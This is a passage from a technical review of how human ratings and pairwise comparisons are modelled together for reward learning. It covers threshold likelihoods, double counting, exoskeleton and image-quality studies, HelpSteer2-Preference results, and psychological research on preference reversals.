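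The usual conversion of ratings to comparisons discards ties, which are pairs with equal ratings. When c_o is 1, A and B in the example (with rewards of 1 and 0) tie 21% of the time. The conversion also loses the level of the ratings, since two 1s and two 5s are both ties, and the size of the difference, since 5 against 1 becomes the same as 5 against 4. It drops any answer whose prompt has no other rated answer.

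*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) partly avoids this. People first rated distorted images on a four-step scale from 0 to −3. The researchers converted these ratings into comparisons, then collected direct comparisons for the pairs that the ratings left ambiguous. They also kept the undistorted original in the data as a fixed point, which preserves some of the information about level. The design collects direct comparisons where ratings are weakest, but it never checks pairs that the ratings put in the wrong order.

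The converted comparisons also have a different noise level from real comparisons. With c_o = 1, A gets the higher rating 55% of the time and B 24%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these wins estimates a gap of 0.82, although the true gap is 1. With c_o = 2.5, the estimate falls to 0.33. Fitting converted and real comparisons together with a single noise scale therefore shrinks the estimated gaps between answers.

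Converting ratings into pairs also double-counts them, which is harder to notice. Twenty answers to one prompt with one rating each yield up to 190 pairs. The Bradley-Terry model treats these as 190 independent judgements, but there were only 20. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) states that such models assume an option gets a fresh random error in each comparison. Pairs made from ratings violate this assumption because the error in answer A's rating is the same in all 19 of its pairs. If A gets a 1 by mistake, it loses up to 19 times. In terms of Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely data locate a parameter, the model treats that one rating as roughly ten times as informative as it is, and its standard error for A is about three times too small.

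A developer who has to convert ratings into pairwise comparisons can use each rating in only one pair, or divide each pair's weight by the number of pairs its answers appear in. The ordered logit term needs neither adjustment because it uses each rating once, and it also keeps ties.

### How much one judgement tells

A comparison conveys at most one bit of information. Li and colleagues note that a rating with n categories can convey up to log2(n) bits, which is 2.3 for five categories. A five-category rating reaches that limit only if all five ratings are equally likely and the rater makes no errors.

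How much a developer learns from a noisy judgement depends on what the developer already knows. Ye and Doermann measure this with expected information gain, which is how unpredictable the judgement is now minus how unpredictable it would still be if the reward were known. The table applies this measure to one answer whose reward is equally likely to be either of two values. The comparisons have c_p = 1 and are made against another answer whose reward is already known.

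| Judgement | Is the reward −3 or 3? | Is the reward 0 or 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an answer halfway between | 0.72 bits | 0.044 bits |
| Comparison with an answer at 6 | 0.02 bits | 0.0007 bits |
| Rating, c_o = 1 | 0.79 bits | 0.054 bits |
| Rating, c_o = 2.5 | 0.26 bits | 0.009 bits |

A rating reliably gives a rough idea of an answer's quality because it needs no partner. A comparison gives little information if the partner is obviously better, and a developer can't know which partners are suitable before anyone has judged the answers. Among answers already known to be close, a comparison with a well-matched partner gives about five times as much information as a rating with c_o = 2.5. With equal noise scales, the rating gives slightly more, so the usual claim that comparisons are better for fine distinctions holds only if they are less noisy.

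The same holds when both rewards are unknown. Estimating a reward gap of 1 between A and B with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 81 comparisons of the two. If the cutpoints are known, it takes about 100 ratings of each answer when c_o is 1 and about 640 of each when c_o is 2.5.

Ratings also reveal little about the difference between two answers when very careful raters put both in the same category. With c_o = 0.1, answers with rewards of 1.3 and 1.7 both get a 4 more than 99% of the time, so even thousands of ratings would hardly separate them. Equally careful raters comparing the two directly, with c_p = 0.1, would pick the better one 98% of the time. Some noise in the ratings helps here, because close answers then get different shares of 3s and 5s. Adding categories also helps if people can use them consistently.

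Measured noise is usually lower for comparisons than for ratings, but not always. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found in experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk that a single comparison was less noisy than a single score in a variety of tasks, but typically conveyed less information. Comparisons gave smaller final errors only where their noise was low enough.

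AI judges show a similar pattern. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two language models judged six candidate answers to each of 300 situations. Their verdicts correlated at 0.71 when they scored candidates relative to a reference answer and at 0.36 when they scored them separately. A correlation of 0.8 would require 1.6 relative judgements per candidate or about seven separate ones, by a standard formula. However, separate scores were already fairly reliable for the answers' general quality.

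*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested how well AI judges assess people's emotional reactions to news. When GPT-5.4 scored each item from 1 to 7, its scores put 75.5% of pairs in the same order as human ratings of how positive the emotion was, but only 65.6% of pairs whose human ratings were one point apart. A scale built from comparisons did better by 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points over all pairs and by 1.7 to 4.9 on the close ones. Its lead was no larger for close pairs, where comparisons should help most. The comparison scale used five judges and the direct scores used one, so the extra judges may account for part of the lead.

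These considerations suggest collecting ratings first, then comparing answers with similar ratings. Ye and Doermann's method and Goldberger and Rudi's both choose each new judgement by what it is expected to add. Ye and Doermann assume equal noise per item, so they raise the noise for ratings by a small hand-set amount to avoid asking for too many ratings. They found the results sensitive to that amount.

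Ratings reveal the average quality of all the items, which comparisons cannot. Goldberger and Rudi found that a method that rewards any reduction in uncertainty will collect extra ratings to learn this average, even though it doesn't affect which items are best. They changed their objective to give no credit for learning it. A developer who only wants to rank answers within each prompt should likewise give no credit for learning the average quality of that prompt's answers, while one who needs to know whether the answers are any good should give full credit for it.

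## What happened when ratings and comparisons were used together?

Several research groups have fitted one model to both ratings and comparisons, and most report good results. Few show that the second kind of feedback was worth collecting. A study could test this by training on the mixture, on ratings alone and on comparisons alone, with the same amount of data each time. Most studies instead add one kind to the other, so the mixture also contains more data.

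The fields also treat ratings differently. Two robotics projects have used a threshold likelihood with cutpoints. Image researchers put ratings and comparisons into one likelihood but treat a rating as a number. *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained a language model first on ratings, using squared error, and then on comparisons.

### Exoskeletons and the gaits to avoid

Li and colleagues tested the full joint likelihood on three people without disabilities, who walked in Atalante, a powered leg exoskeleton. The 1,750 possible gaits varied in step length, step duration, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Each person tried 40 gaits and rated each one very bad, bad, neutral or good. They could also say whether a gait was better or worse than the one before.

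The ratings did something that comparisons could not. "Very bad" meant that the person felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait. Li and colleagues wanted to map each person's tastes without putting them through many such gaits, so the algorithm considered a gait only if

estimated reward + λ × uncertainty > b_1

where b_1 is the cutpoint between "very bad" and "bad", the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the estimate, and λ was 0.45. Suppose b_1 is 0 and a gait has an estimated reward of −0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the left side is 0.07 and the algorithm may try the gait. If trials of similar gaits reduce the standard deviation to 0.4, the left side falls to −0.02 and the algorithm leaves the gait alone. A model trained only on comparisons could rank the gaits, but it would have no b_1 and so no way of knowing where the unsafe ones begin.

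The restriction seems to do little harm to the algorithm's predictions. In simulations with 50 artificial reward functions and a stricter λ of −0.45, the algorithm predicted comparisons among the acceptable gaits about as well as an unrestricted search and predicted ratings slightly better.

The test used the last ten gaits that each person tried. Most of the predicted ratings fell within one category of the person's own, but this is easy to achieve on a four-category scale. A model that always predicted "neutral" would miss by more than one category only when the person answered "very bad", and the test excluded gaits that the model predicted would be very bad. The model also had data on fewer than 2% of the possible gaits. Li and colleagues list the high noise in the ratings as a limitation and suggest that the noise may depend on a person's experience with exoskeletons and on the order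 of the gaits.

Li and colleagues fixed the cutpoints in advance, which meant deciding how wide "bad" and "neutral" are for each person. In their simulations of noisy feedback, rating noise ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 and comparison noise from 0.02 to 0.06, so ratings were five times as noisy at both ends of the range. They reason that people must remember every earlier gait to rate consistently, but only the last two to make a comparison. That is plausible, but a factor of five is far more than image researchers have measured, and Li and colleagues leave measuring the noise in exoskeleton ratings to future work.

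The human experiment did not test ratings alone or comparisons alone. Tucker and colleagues came closer to doing so in simulations for their toolbox, POLAR, which uses the same threshold likelihood. POLAR also accepts suggestions such as "I would prefer a faster gait", which it treats as somewhat noisier comparisons won by the suggested gait. Learning improved with each kind of feedback they added, across 50 simulated runs per condition.

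This result is close to guaranteed. The program generated the artificial ratings and comparisons from the same formulas that the model uses to interpret them, and it added each kind of feedback to the others instead of replacing them. The model with all three kinds therefore had the most data and largely correct assumptions about it. Still, counting trials instead of answers makes sense in this field because walking in an exoskeleton takes much longer than answering a question about it. After each walk, a researcher may as well ask for both a rating and a comparison.

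### Turning exoskeleton ratings into weighted comparisons

In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (September 2026), Baek, Park and Kim collected both ratings and comparisons but dropped the threshold likelihood for ratings. They asked whether a person's preferences at one walking speed help to predict their preferences at another. Of the nine healthy adults who took part, six walked with a motorised ankle support at three speeds, six lifted weights with a motorised elbow support under five combinations of load and prior exercise, and three did both.

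After each setting, participants rated it as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable. They then compared it with the previous one and could declare a tie. This produced 101 ratings and 100 comparisons per person at each walking speed, and 26 ratings and 25 comparisons in each elbow condition.

The direct comparisons do have a threshold model, an ordered probit with cutpoints at −0.15 and 0.15 and a noise standard deviation of 0.20. Under this model, two equally good settings tie 55% of the time. Baek and colleagues chose the cutpoints and noise level in advance and used them for everyone.

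The method converts the ratings into extra comparisons. It pairs each rated setting with every setting that has a different rating in the same condition, unless the person has already compared the two directly. The higher-rated setting counts as the winner. The method divides a total weight of 0.5 among each rating's pairs and gives each direct comparison a weight of 1.

Suppose a person tries five settings in order. The direct comparisons cover settings 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. The ratings then add these pairs:

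| Setting | Rating | Paired with | Weight for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | 4 and 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Unacceptable | 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Acceptable | 5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Ambiguous | 1 and 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Unacceptable | 1 and 3 | 0.25 |

Each pair appears twice, once from each side, so the pair of settings 1 and 4 has a combined weight of 0.5. The five ratings have a total weight of 2.5, and the four direct comparisons have a total weight of 4.

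The weights largely prevent the double counting that occurs when every pair of ratings counts as a full comparison. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons made from the same rating still depend on one another.

But weighting can't recover the information lost in converting ratings to comparisons. If a person rates every setting at the fastest speed as unacceptable, the ratings are all the same, so the model can't tell that the person dislikes all of those settings.

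Baek and colleagues also removed conflicts between ratings and comparisons. If a participant preferred the setting they had rated lower, they had to repeat the current rating and the comparison until the two agreed. The model used only the final answers. Repeating the questions probably caught some careless mistakes, but it means the errors in ratings and comparisons are no longer independent. Discarding the earlier answers also hides how often people's first answers disagreed, and a joint model needs that information to estimate how reliable each kind of answer is.

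With five settings tried in each condition, sharing data between conditions raised the correlation with a reference map of the person's preferences from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. The reference map came from fitting the same kind of model to all of a person's data for that condition, so the correlation mainly measures how quickly the model approaches its final fit. On held-out comparisons, which are a better test, the average prediction loss was 0.810 for the ankle and 1.006 for the elbow. Assigning equal probabilities to a win, a tie and a loss would give a prediction loss of 1.10, so the elbow model was only slightly better than guessing.

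All the methods in these tests learned from the same ratings and comparisons, so the results are about the benefit of sharing data between speeds or loads. They don't show whether the ratings improved anything.

### A straight line instead of cutpoints

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues combined ratings and comparisons of images without a threshold model. They assumed that a straight line connects the two scales:

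a × rating + b = quality + noise

The noise is normally distributed, and the model estimates a, b and the size of the noise together with the quality of every image. The rating part of the likelihood is therefore squared error with learned units. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues objected that the cutpoints in Ye and Doermann's earlier model make fitting harder and don't suit continuous scales. The objection is reasonable for a slider from 0 to 100, where a full threshold model would need about a hundred cutpoints.

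The line fits well overall. For compressed high-dynamic-range videos, which cover a wider range of brightness than ordinary ones, ratings correlated at 0.98 with a scale built from comparisons alone. For TID2013, a collection of distorted images, the correlation was about 0.90. A few of the worst TID2013 images departed from the line because the comparisons placed them lower than the ratings did. This could be because an image that scores near 0 leaves little room on the rating scale for a worse one. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did not think the evidence was strong enough to give up the straight line.

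Adding ratings to the comparisons hardly changed the results. In both datasets, the combined scale had a rank correlation of 0.998 with the scale from comparisons alone. This is unsurprising for TID2013, because the combined data had only about 3,700 ratings and more than 500,000 comparisons.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used four tasks with known true answers, which Shah and colleagues had given to online workers. The table shows the root-mean-square error of each estimate. The comparisons of people's ages could not produce a single scale without ratings.

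| Task | Ratings only | Comparisons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.258 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| People's ages from photographs | 0.442 | Not possible | 0.388 |
| Frequency of piano notes | 0.602 | 0.316 | 0.334 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 0.785 | 0.953 | 0.892 |

Combining ratings and comparisons reduced the error in two of the four tasks. In the other two, the combined estimate had a larger error than the better kind of feedback alone. Even the gain for distances may come from having more data. Workers spent 15,176 seconds on the ratings and 12,844 on the comparisons, so the combined estimate used 85% more time than the ratings alone. If errors shrink with the square root of the time spent, the same extra time on ratings would have cut the error from 0.258 to 0.190, almost exactly the error of the combined estimate.

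The spelling task shows a limit of any joint likelihood. If the errors in the two estimates had been independent, a well-weighted average would have had an error of about 0.61. The actual error was 0.892, so ratings and comparisons probably shared some mistakes. Workers who miss a spelling error when counting errors are likely to also miss it when comparing two texts.

### The same time for each kind of feedback

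Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues ran a fairer test in simulation. They generated artificial judgements of 30 images with assumed true qualities, and plotted the error against the time people would have needed to make those judgements. The times came from TID2013, where a rating took 7.7 seconds and a comparison took 3.4. In the mixed condition, half the simulated observers gave ratings and half made comparisons.

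The less noisy kind of feedback did best on its own, and a mixture of the two usually fell in between. Comparisons alone were the most efficient when ratings had 1.24 times as much noise per item, which is the ratio measured for TID2013. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues recommend mixing when nobody knows which kind is noisier. They also suggest collecting both kinds for a few items in a pilot study, then using the estimated noise ratio to choose between them for the main study.

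A second simulation supports combining ratings and comparisons more strongly. The comparisons formed two groups with no links between them, and a fifth of the ratings were missing. The table compares designs that take nearly the same total time.

| Design | Simulated observers | Time in seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 20 | 4,620 | 0.277 |
| Comparisons only, all connected | 10 | 4,590 | 0.200 |
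| Both, comparisons in two separate groups | 10 | 4,677 | 0.207 |

The mixture did nearly as well as fully connected comparisons, although its own comparisons gave no information about how the two groups relate. This is the relevant case for reward models because comparisons within prompts form a separate group for every prompt. The simulation is still optimistic for that use because it had only two groups and generated the ratings from the same straight-line model that it later fitted.

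### Joining datasets that have separate scales

*Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* applied the method to four existing collections totaling 4,159 images. Three had only ratings, and the fourth, TID2013, had mainly comparisons. To connect the collections, 20 people made 6,000 new comparisons, many between images from different collections. The final fit used 571,215 comparisons and 27,676 ratings, with all undistorted originals fixed at zero.

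The researchers tested the scale on comparisons they had left out of the fit. For two of the collections, differences on the scale had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with the share of people who preferred one image to another. An older method, which aligns datasets using automatic quality measures, reached 0.56. The new scale also correctly ordered 97% of pairs whose images were at least one unit apart, the distance at which 75% of people choose the better image.

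The older method scored lower mostly because it had no comparisons between collections to learn from, so we can't use the scores to judge whether a straight line works better or worse than cutpoints.

The paper also describes a failed experiment relevant to reward models. The researchers trained one neural network on all four collections at once, hoping it would learn how the scales were related without any new comparisons. The network gave each image a score on a common scale, and a separate linear function for each collection converted that score into the collection's own units. On pairs of images from different collections, the common score had a correlation of only 0.27 with people's choices.

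This is hard because each collection has its own line. Raising the common score of every image in one collection, and lowering that collection's intercept to compensate, leaves the training loss unchanged. Only the network's tendency to give similar images similar scores works against such a shift. A reward model with a separate output layer for each rating dataset allows the same shift, so good predictions on every dataset do not show that its shared score is comparable between them.

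Gushchin and colleagues adapted the method to the Bradley-Terry model for their 6,240 compressed videos, with ratings from 1,496 participants on a scale from 0 to 20. Their model again uses no cutpoints and relates ratings to quality linearly, but the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, so an unusually low rating has far more influence than an unusually high one.

Gushchin and colleagues report a high correlation between the combined scores and the scores from comparisons alone. This is a weak check, because both sets of scores were computed using the comparisons. People compared only versions of the same source video, so the position of one source relative to another depends on the ratings. The paper has no held-out comparisons between sources to test these relative positions.

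Their benchmark of automatic quality measures shows why those positions matter. On the public part of the dataset, six measures had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with people's comparisons, calculated separately for each group of versions of one source. Across all sources, their correlations with average ratings were only 0.44 to 0.77. The second calculation used ratings instead of comparisons, so the change in grouping may not explain the whole drop. But a measure can evidently be very good at ordering versions of one video and poor at identifying which videos look bad. A reward model tested only on pairs of answers to the same prompt could have the same weakness without anyone noticing.

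### Ratings first, then comparisons

The best-known language-model experiment is *HelpSteer2-Preference* (October 2024). Annotators rated two answers to a prompt on several five-point scales, including helpfulness, and then said which was better and by how much. Three to five people judged most tasks.

Ratings and comparisons agreed closely. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded comparison. Annotators compared the answers just after rating them, so a wish to be consistent may explain part of this agreement. The comparisons still added detail. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators' combined judgement favoured one of them 45.5% of the time.

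The researchers trained reward models without cutpoints from the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They used squared error for ratings and a plain, margin or weighted Bradley-Terry loss for comparisons. To combine the two, they trained a model on helpfulness ratings and then continued training it on comparisons. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| First stage | Second stage | Accuracy |
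|---|---|---|
| Ratings | None | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | None | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | None | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted loss | None | 92.7 |
| Ratings | Comparisons, plain loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings | Comparisons, margin loss | 93.0 |
| Ratings | Comparisons, weighted loss | 93.7 |
| Ratings | Pairs made from the ratings, weighted loss | 92.9 |
| Comparisons, weighted loss | Ratings | 92.2 |

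Starting from the ratings model raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points with all three comparison losses. Adding comparisons to the ratings model helped less. It raised accuracy with the weighted loss, made no difference with the margin loss and lowered accuracy with the plain loss.

The gain from starting with ratings may not come from the information in them. Two-stage training is longer, and the researchers suggest that the ratings model is a better starting point because an untrained reward model begins with a high loss. The run with pairs made from the ratings helps to separate these explanations because it has the same two stages but no new human judgements. Its accuracy was 92.9, about the same as with ratings alone. Replacing those pairs with real comparisons raised accuracy to 93.7. This 0.8-point difference is the paper's cleanest estimate of what the direct comparisons contributed.

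The difference is also small. On 2,985 pairs, an accuracy near 93% has a standard error of about half a point, and choosing checkpoints by their RewardBench scores adds to the uncertainty. The researchers later learned that 42 training prompts shared a run of seven words with a benchmark prompt. Without those prompts, the best two-stage model's score dropped from 93.7 to 93.3. The ratings model may have benefited from the same overlap, so the two-stage model's lead might have shrunk less than these figures suggest.

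Cleaner labels made more difference than combining ratings with comparisons. The researchers kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Keeping the disputed pairs lowered the best two-stage model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the judgements as well lowered it to 92.3. This filtering also makes it harder to claim that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. On a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, agreement between annotators was 0.88 for the filtered comparisons and 0.79 for helpfulness ratings. Much of that lead comes from discarding disagreement, since agreement on the comparisons was 0.49 before the researchers removed the outliers, the disputed pairs and the pairs with no overall preference.

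Training in two stages differs from using a joint likelihood because nothing in the second stage keeps the model fitted to the ratings it learned in the first. The order of the stages also mattered. Training on comparisons and then on ratings gave 92.2, less than training on ratings alone.

The scores also lose their absolute meaning after training on comparisons. The ratings model predicts helpfulness from 0 to 4, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. After training on comparisons and a final step that pushed the weights further in the same direction, the best model reached 94.1 on RewardBench and led the leaderboard at the time, but the scores it gave the benchmark's answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. An answer with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. The researchers therefore recommend the ratings model for filtering training data by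 an absolute standard, and the comparison-trained model for training a policy.

A joint likelihood could keep both properties, because the ratings would still fix the level while the comparisons refined the order. A developer could test this directly with the HelpSteer2 labels by training the same network on a fixed number of ratings with an ordered logit, on the same number of comparisons, and on a half-and-half mixture with the joint likelihood. Ideally, the ratings and comparisons in the mixture would come from different annotators. The test would also need held-out ratings, because correctly rating both answers as bad does not improve a model's RewardBench score.

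## Do ratings and comparisons measure the same reward?

A joint likelihood for the HelpSteer2 labels would use the same reward r for ratings and comparisons. It would let ratings be noisier and give them cutpoints, but it would allow no other difference between the two. If this shared-reward assumption holds, each kind of label helps the model predict the other. Otherwise, the model combines measurements of two different things into one reward.

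People who accept that ratings and comparisons measure the same reward think an annotator has a fairly stable value for each answer. Rating and choosing both reveal that value with some error, and the errors average out over many judgements. Others think that whether annotators rate or choose changes which features matter to them. Someone choosing between two answers may look for the mistake that separates them, while someone rating a single answer may mostly notice how well it reads. On this view, people partly construct their preferences in response to the question, so collecting more judgements only makes the difference between ratings and comparisons clearer.

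### Preference reversals

The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets and, about an hour later, to name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and the riskier bet a 33% chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. Over six such pairs, students chose the safer bet 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. They priced the riskier bet higher in 83% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one, but priced the safer bet higher in only 6% of the cases where they had chosen the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set a price by starting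 from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards too little, whereas a choice has no such starting point.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic gave a more general account in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), in which the weight of each feature depends on the response mode. Money counts for more when people respond with a sum of money. The most important feature counts for more in a choice than in a matching task, where people adjust one option until it is as good as the other. Suppose chatbot answer A scores 4 for accuracy and 1 for clarity, while answer B scores 2 and 4. If a person weights the two features equally when rating, A is worth 2.5 and B 3.0. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 when they choose, A is worth 3.1 and B 2.6. The same person would then rate B higher but choose A, without making any mistake.

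Lichtenstein and Slovic, however, grouped attractiveness ratings with choices rather than with prices, because ratings and choices both depended mainly on the chance of winning. A later paper, *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, reports a difference between ratings and choices. People favoured the option that was better on the most important feature most often in choices and graded comparisons, less often in ratings, and least often in matching and pricing.

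In *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) had 48 students rate 36 gambles, price them, and say which gamble in a pair they preferred and how strongly. The tasks produced systematically different rankings of the gambles, even in a second experiment where the payment scheme encouraged consistency. Mellers and colleagues argue that people give probabilities and amounts of money the same subjective values in every task but combine them differently, adding them for ratings and multiplying them for prices. A gamble with subjective values of 1 and 9 would therefore be rated higher than one with values of 4 and 5, but priced lower. The comparisons fitted a third rule, in which a feature's weight depends on how much the two gambles differ on it. If people compare chatbot answers that way, no single reward per answer can explain even the comparisons.

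### Can noise explain the reversals?

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of the noise explanation. In their "null model", a share p of responses come from a true preference for the safer bet, and the rest from a true preference for the riskier one. People misreport the true preference with one error rate in choices and another in prices. The two kinds of reversal then differ in frequency by

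(2p − 1) × (price error rate − choice error rate)

Lopsided reversals alone therefore don't rule out a shared preference. For example, with ratings in place of prices, if 80% of people truly prefer A to B and errors occur in 10% of choices and 30% of ratings, then 23% of people will choose A but rate B higher, and 11% will do the opposite. But the gambling data didn't fit the model for any p. Fitting the first experiment would require p(1 − p) to be 0.295, and its largest possible value is 0.25.

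More elaborate noise models do better. *Preference reversals and probabilistic choice* (Blavatskyy) shows that people who choose probabilistically can produce systematic reversals. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) tests the noise explanation more strictly by repeating the questions. In its second experiment, 184 people chose between a safer and a riskier bet eight times and valued each bet four times. Of the 127 who chose the safer bet every time, 102 had a higher median valuation for the riskier one. If noise were the cause, taking medians should have removed most of the effect.

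Their correlations also show that people's answers were consistent within each task but barely consistent between the two tasks. People who gave one risky bet a high value also gave a similar one a high value, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation between a person's stated value for a bet and the value implied by their choices was only 0.17 for the riskier bet and 0.31 for the safer one.

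Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, take a middle position. Reversals became less common when people stated a probability instead of a sum of money, and Blavatskyy's model could explain the ones that remained. Collins and James estimated each person's noise and risk preferences separately for each task, and found that the noise estimates were correlated across tasks but the risk preferences were not. This is a problem for a joint likelihood, which assumes the same preferences in every task and estimates the noise separately for each.

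These experiments show that different response modes can give very different results, but gambles priced in money are probably an extreme case. People pricing a gamble have an obvious number to start from, the largest prize, and a rating from 1 to 5 offers no similar starting point.

### Ratings and rankings of chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for the same problem in language-model feedback. They used Alpaca-7B to generate five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, picked the better answer in each pair or called them equal. Human workers judged 500 of the pairs; thirteen people gave ratings and thirteen others gave comparisons, with four judgements per item. For each pair, the researchers combined three people's ratings and three people's comparisons, then checked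 whether the two results agreed.

| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | Humans | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One says equal, the other picks a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the roughly 60% disagreement therefore consists of ties. Bansal and colleagues also looked for reasons in annotators' explanations. They write in the abstract that people rated dense answers higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. But in the example they discuss in the text, density hurt an answer's rating and helped it in the comparison. A few conflicting explanations are weak evidence of a systematic effect, and they may reflect differences in taste, since different people did the two tasks. Answer length made no clear difference to ratings or comparisons.

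Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. Annotators judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, again using both ratings and comparisons. When people compared answers, the win rate rose from 33.9% for a random Alpaca answer to 39.2% with the ratings model and 45.1% with the comparison model. When people rated the answers separately, the ratings model raised the win rate by 5.0 points and the comparison model raised it by 4.3.

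The comparison model leads by 5.9 points in win rate when evaluated with comparisons, and the ratings model leads by 0.7 when evaluated with ratings. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation method favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback, but each win rate has a standard error of up to two points, so the ratings model's lead could easily be chance. Still, a developer who had evaluated only with ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the comparison model.

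### How much disagreement a single reward produces

Disagreement between ratings and comparisons is common even when one reward lies behind both. Take the earlier pair of answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the usual cutpoints and a noise scale of 1 in both modes. Two independent ratings put the better answer ahead 55% of the time, tie 21% of the time and reverse the order 24% of the time, while an independent forced choice favours the better answer 73% of the time. The chance that the ratings and the choice agree is

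0.73 × 0.55 + 0.27 × 0.24 ≈ 0.46

So ratings and comparisons disagree 54% of the time if ties count as disagreement, and give opposite winners 32% of the time. The agreement rate depends heavily on how far apart the answers' rewards are. It is 38% for two answers that both have a reward of 0.5, and 78% for answers with rewards of 2 and −1. Bansal and colleagues' pairs came from one small model answering the same instruction, so many probably had similar rewards. They also found that pairs with opposite verdicts had more similar ratings than pairs with matching verdicts.

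The right baseline is how often people agree within one mode. Bansal and colleagues measured this for comparisons by checking a fourth person's verdict against the combined verdict of the other three, with half a point when only one side said "equal". The score was 62.7%. Scoring the human table above in the same way gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons, so changing the mode reduced agreement no more than changing the person did. The mode may still have some effect, because the 63.1% compares two verdicts that each combine three people, and these should agree more often than one person agrees with a group.

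In another experiment in the paper, annotators saw both answers side by side but still rated each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these ratings disagreed with those implied by the separate ratings 58% of the time, about as often as the direct comparisons did. Either the ratings are noisy, or seeing both answers together matters more than whether annotators rate them or choose between them.

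### Do annotators have stable preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an ICML argument paper, question an assumption that both sides of this dispute partly share. They argue that only some annotations reflect a settled preference. In their account, others reflect no preference at all, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and still others reflect a judgement formed on the spot or a misunderstanding of the task.

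Their evidence comes from PRISM and PluriHarms, the two datasets Raj used to test corrections for individual raters. They looked for cases where one person had scored very similar material twice on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of such pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two near-identical requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards.

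Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 of the PRISM cases, all with identical text and large differences, by likely cause. They attributed 57% to participants having no preference and 32% to participants constructing one on the spot. These shares depend on the researchers' reading of the content and apply only to cases they had selected for inconsistency.

They also found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and that removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A ceiling effect could explain part of the link between harshness and consistency. Annotators who score most prompts near 100 have little room to give scores 15 points apart, so they will look consistent even if their underlying judgements are as noisy as everyone else's. A threshold model with personal cutpoints could separate this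 effect from a real difference in noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether a richer noise model could account for all this, and answer that the different causes need different treatment. They are partly right. A threshold model can handle missing preferences if its noise scale depends on the prompt, because ratings of greetings would then have almost no influence on the reward. But it cannot treat the effect of wording as noise if the wording shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. The study compares ratings only with other ratings, so it does not directly test whether ratings and comparisons measure the same reward. It does show that a developer needs repeated judgements within each mode before attributing a disagreement to the difference between modes.

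### What would count against a shared reward

If average ratings favored an identifiable kind of answer and majority choices went against it, or the reverse, that would be evidence against a shared reward. For example, long answers might get higher ratings than short answers to the same prompt but lose most direct comparisons with them.

Random error can produce this pattern only if its spread differs between answers, as it did for items A and B. A developer has to rule that out, and median ratings help. If the noise is symmetric, more than half of an answer's ratings fall above a cutpoint exactly when its reward is above that cutpoint. An answer with a higher reward can therefore have a lower average rating, but never a lower median, however noisy the ratings are. A and B both have a median rating of 5. So unequal noise can't explain why short answers win most comparisons if most people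 give long answers a 4 or more and short answers a 3 or less.

Differences in taste are another innocent cause. Suppose three people rate two answers as follows and always choose the one they rated higher.

| Person | Rating of A | Rating of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | B |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | A |
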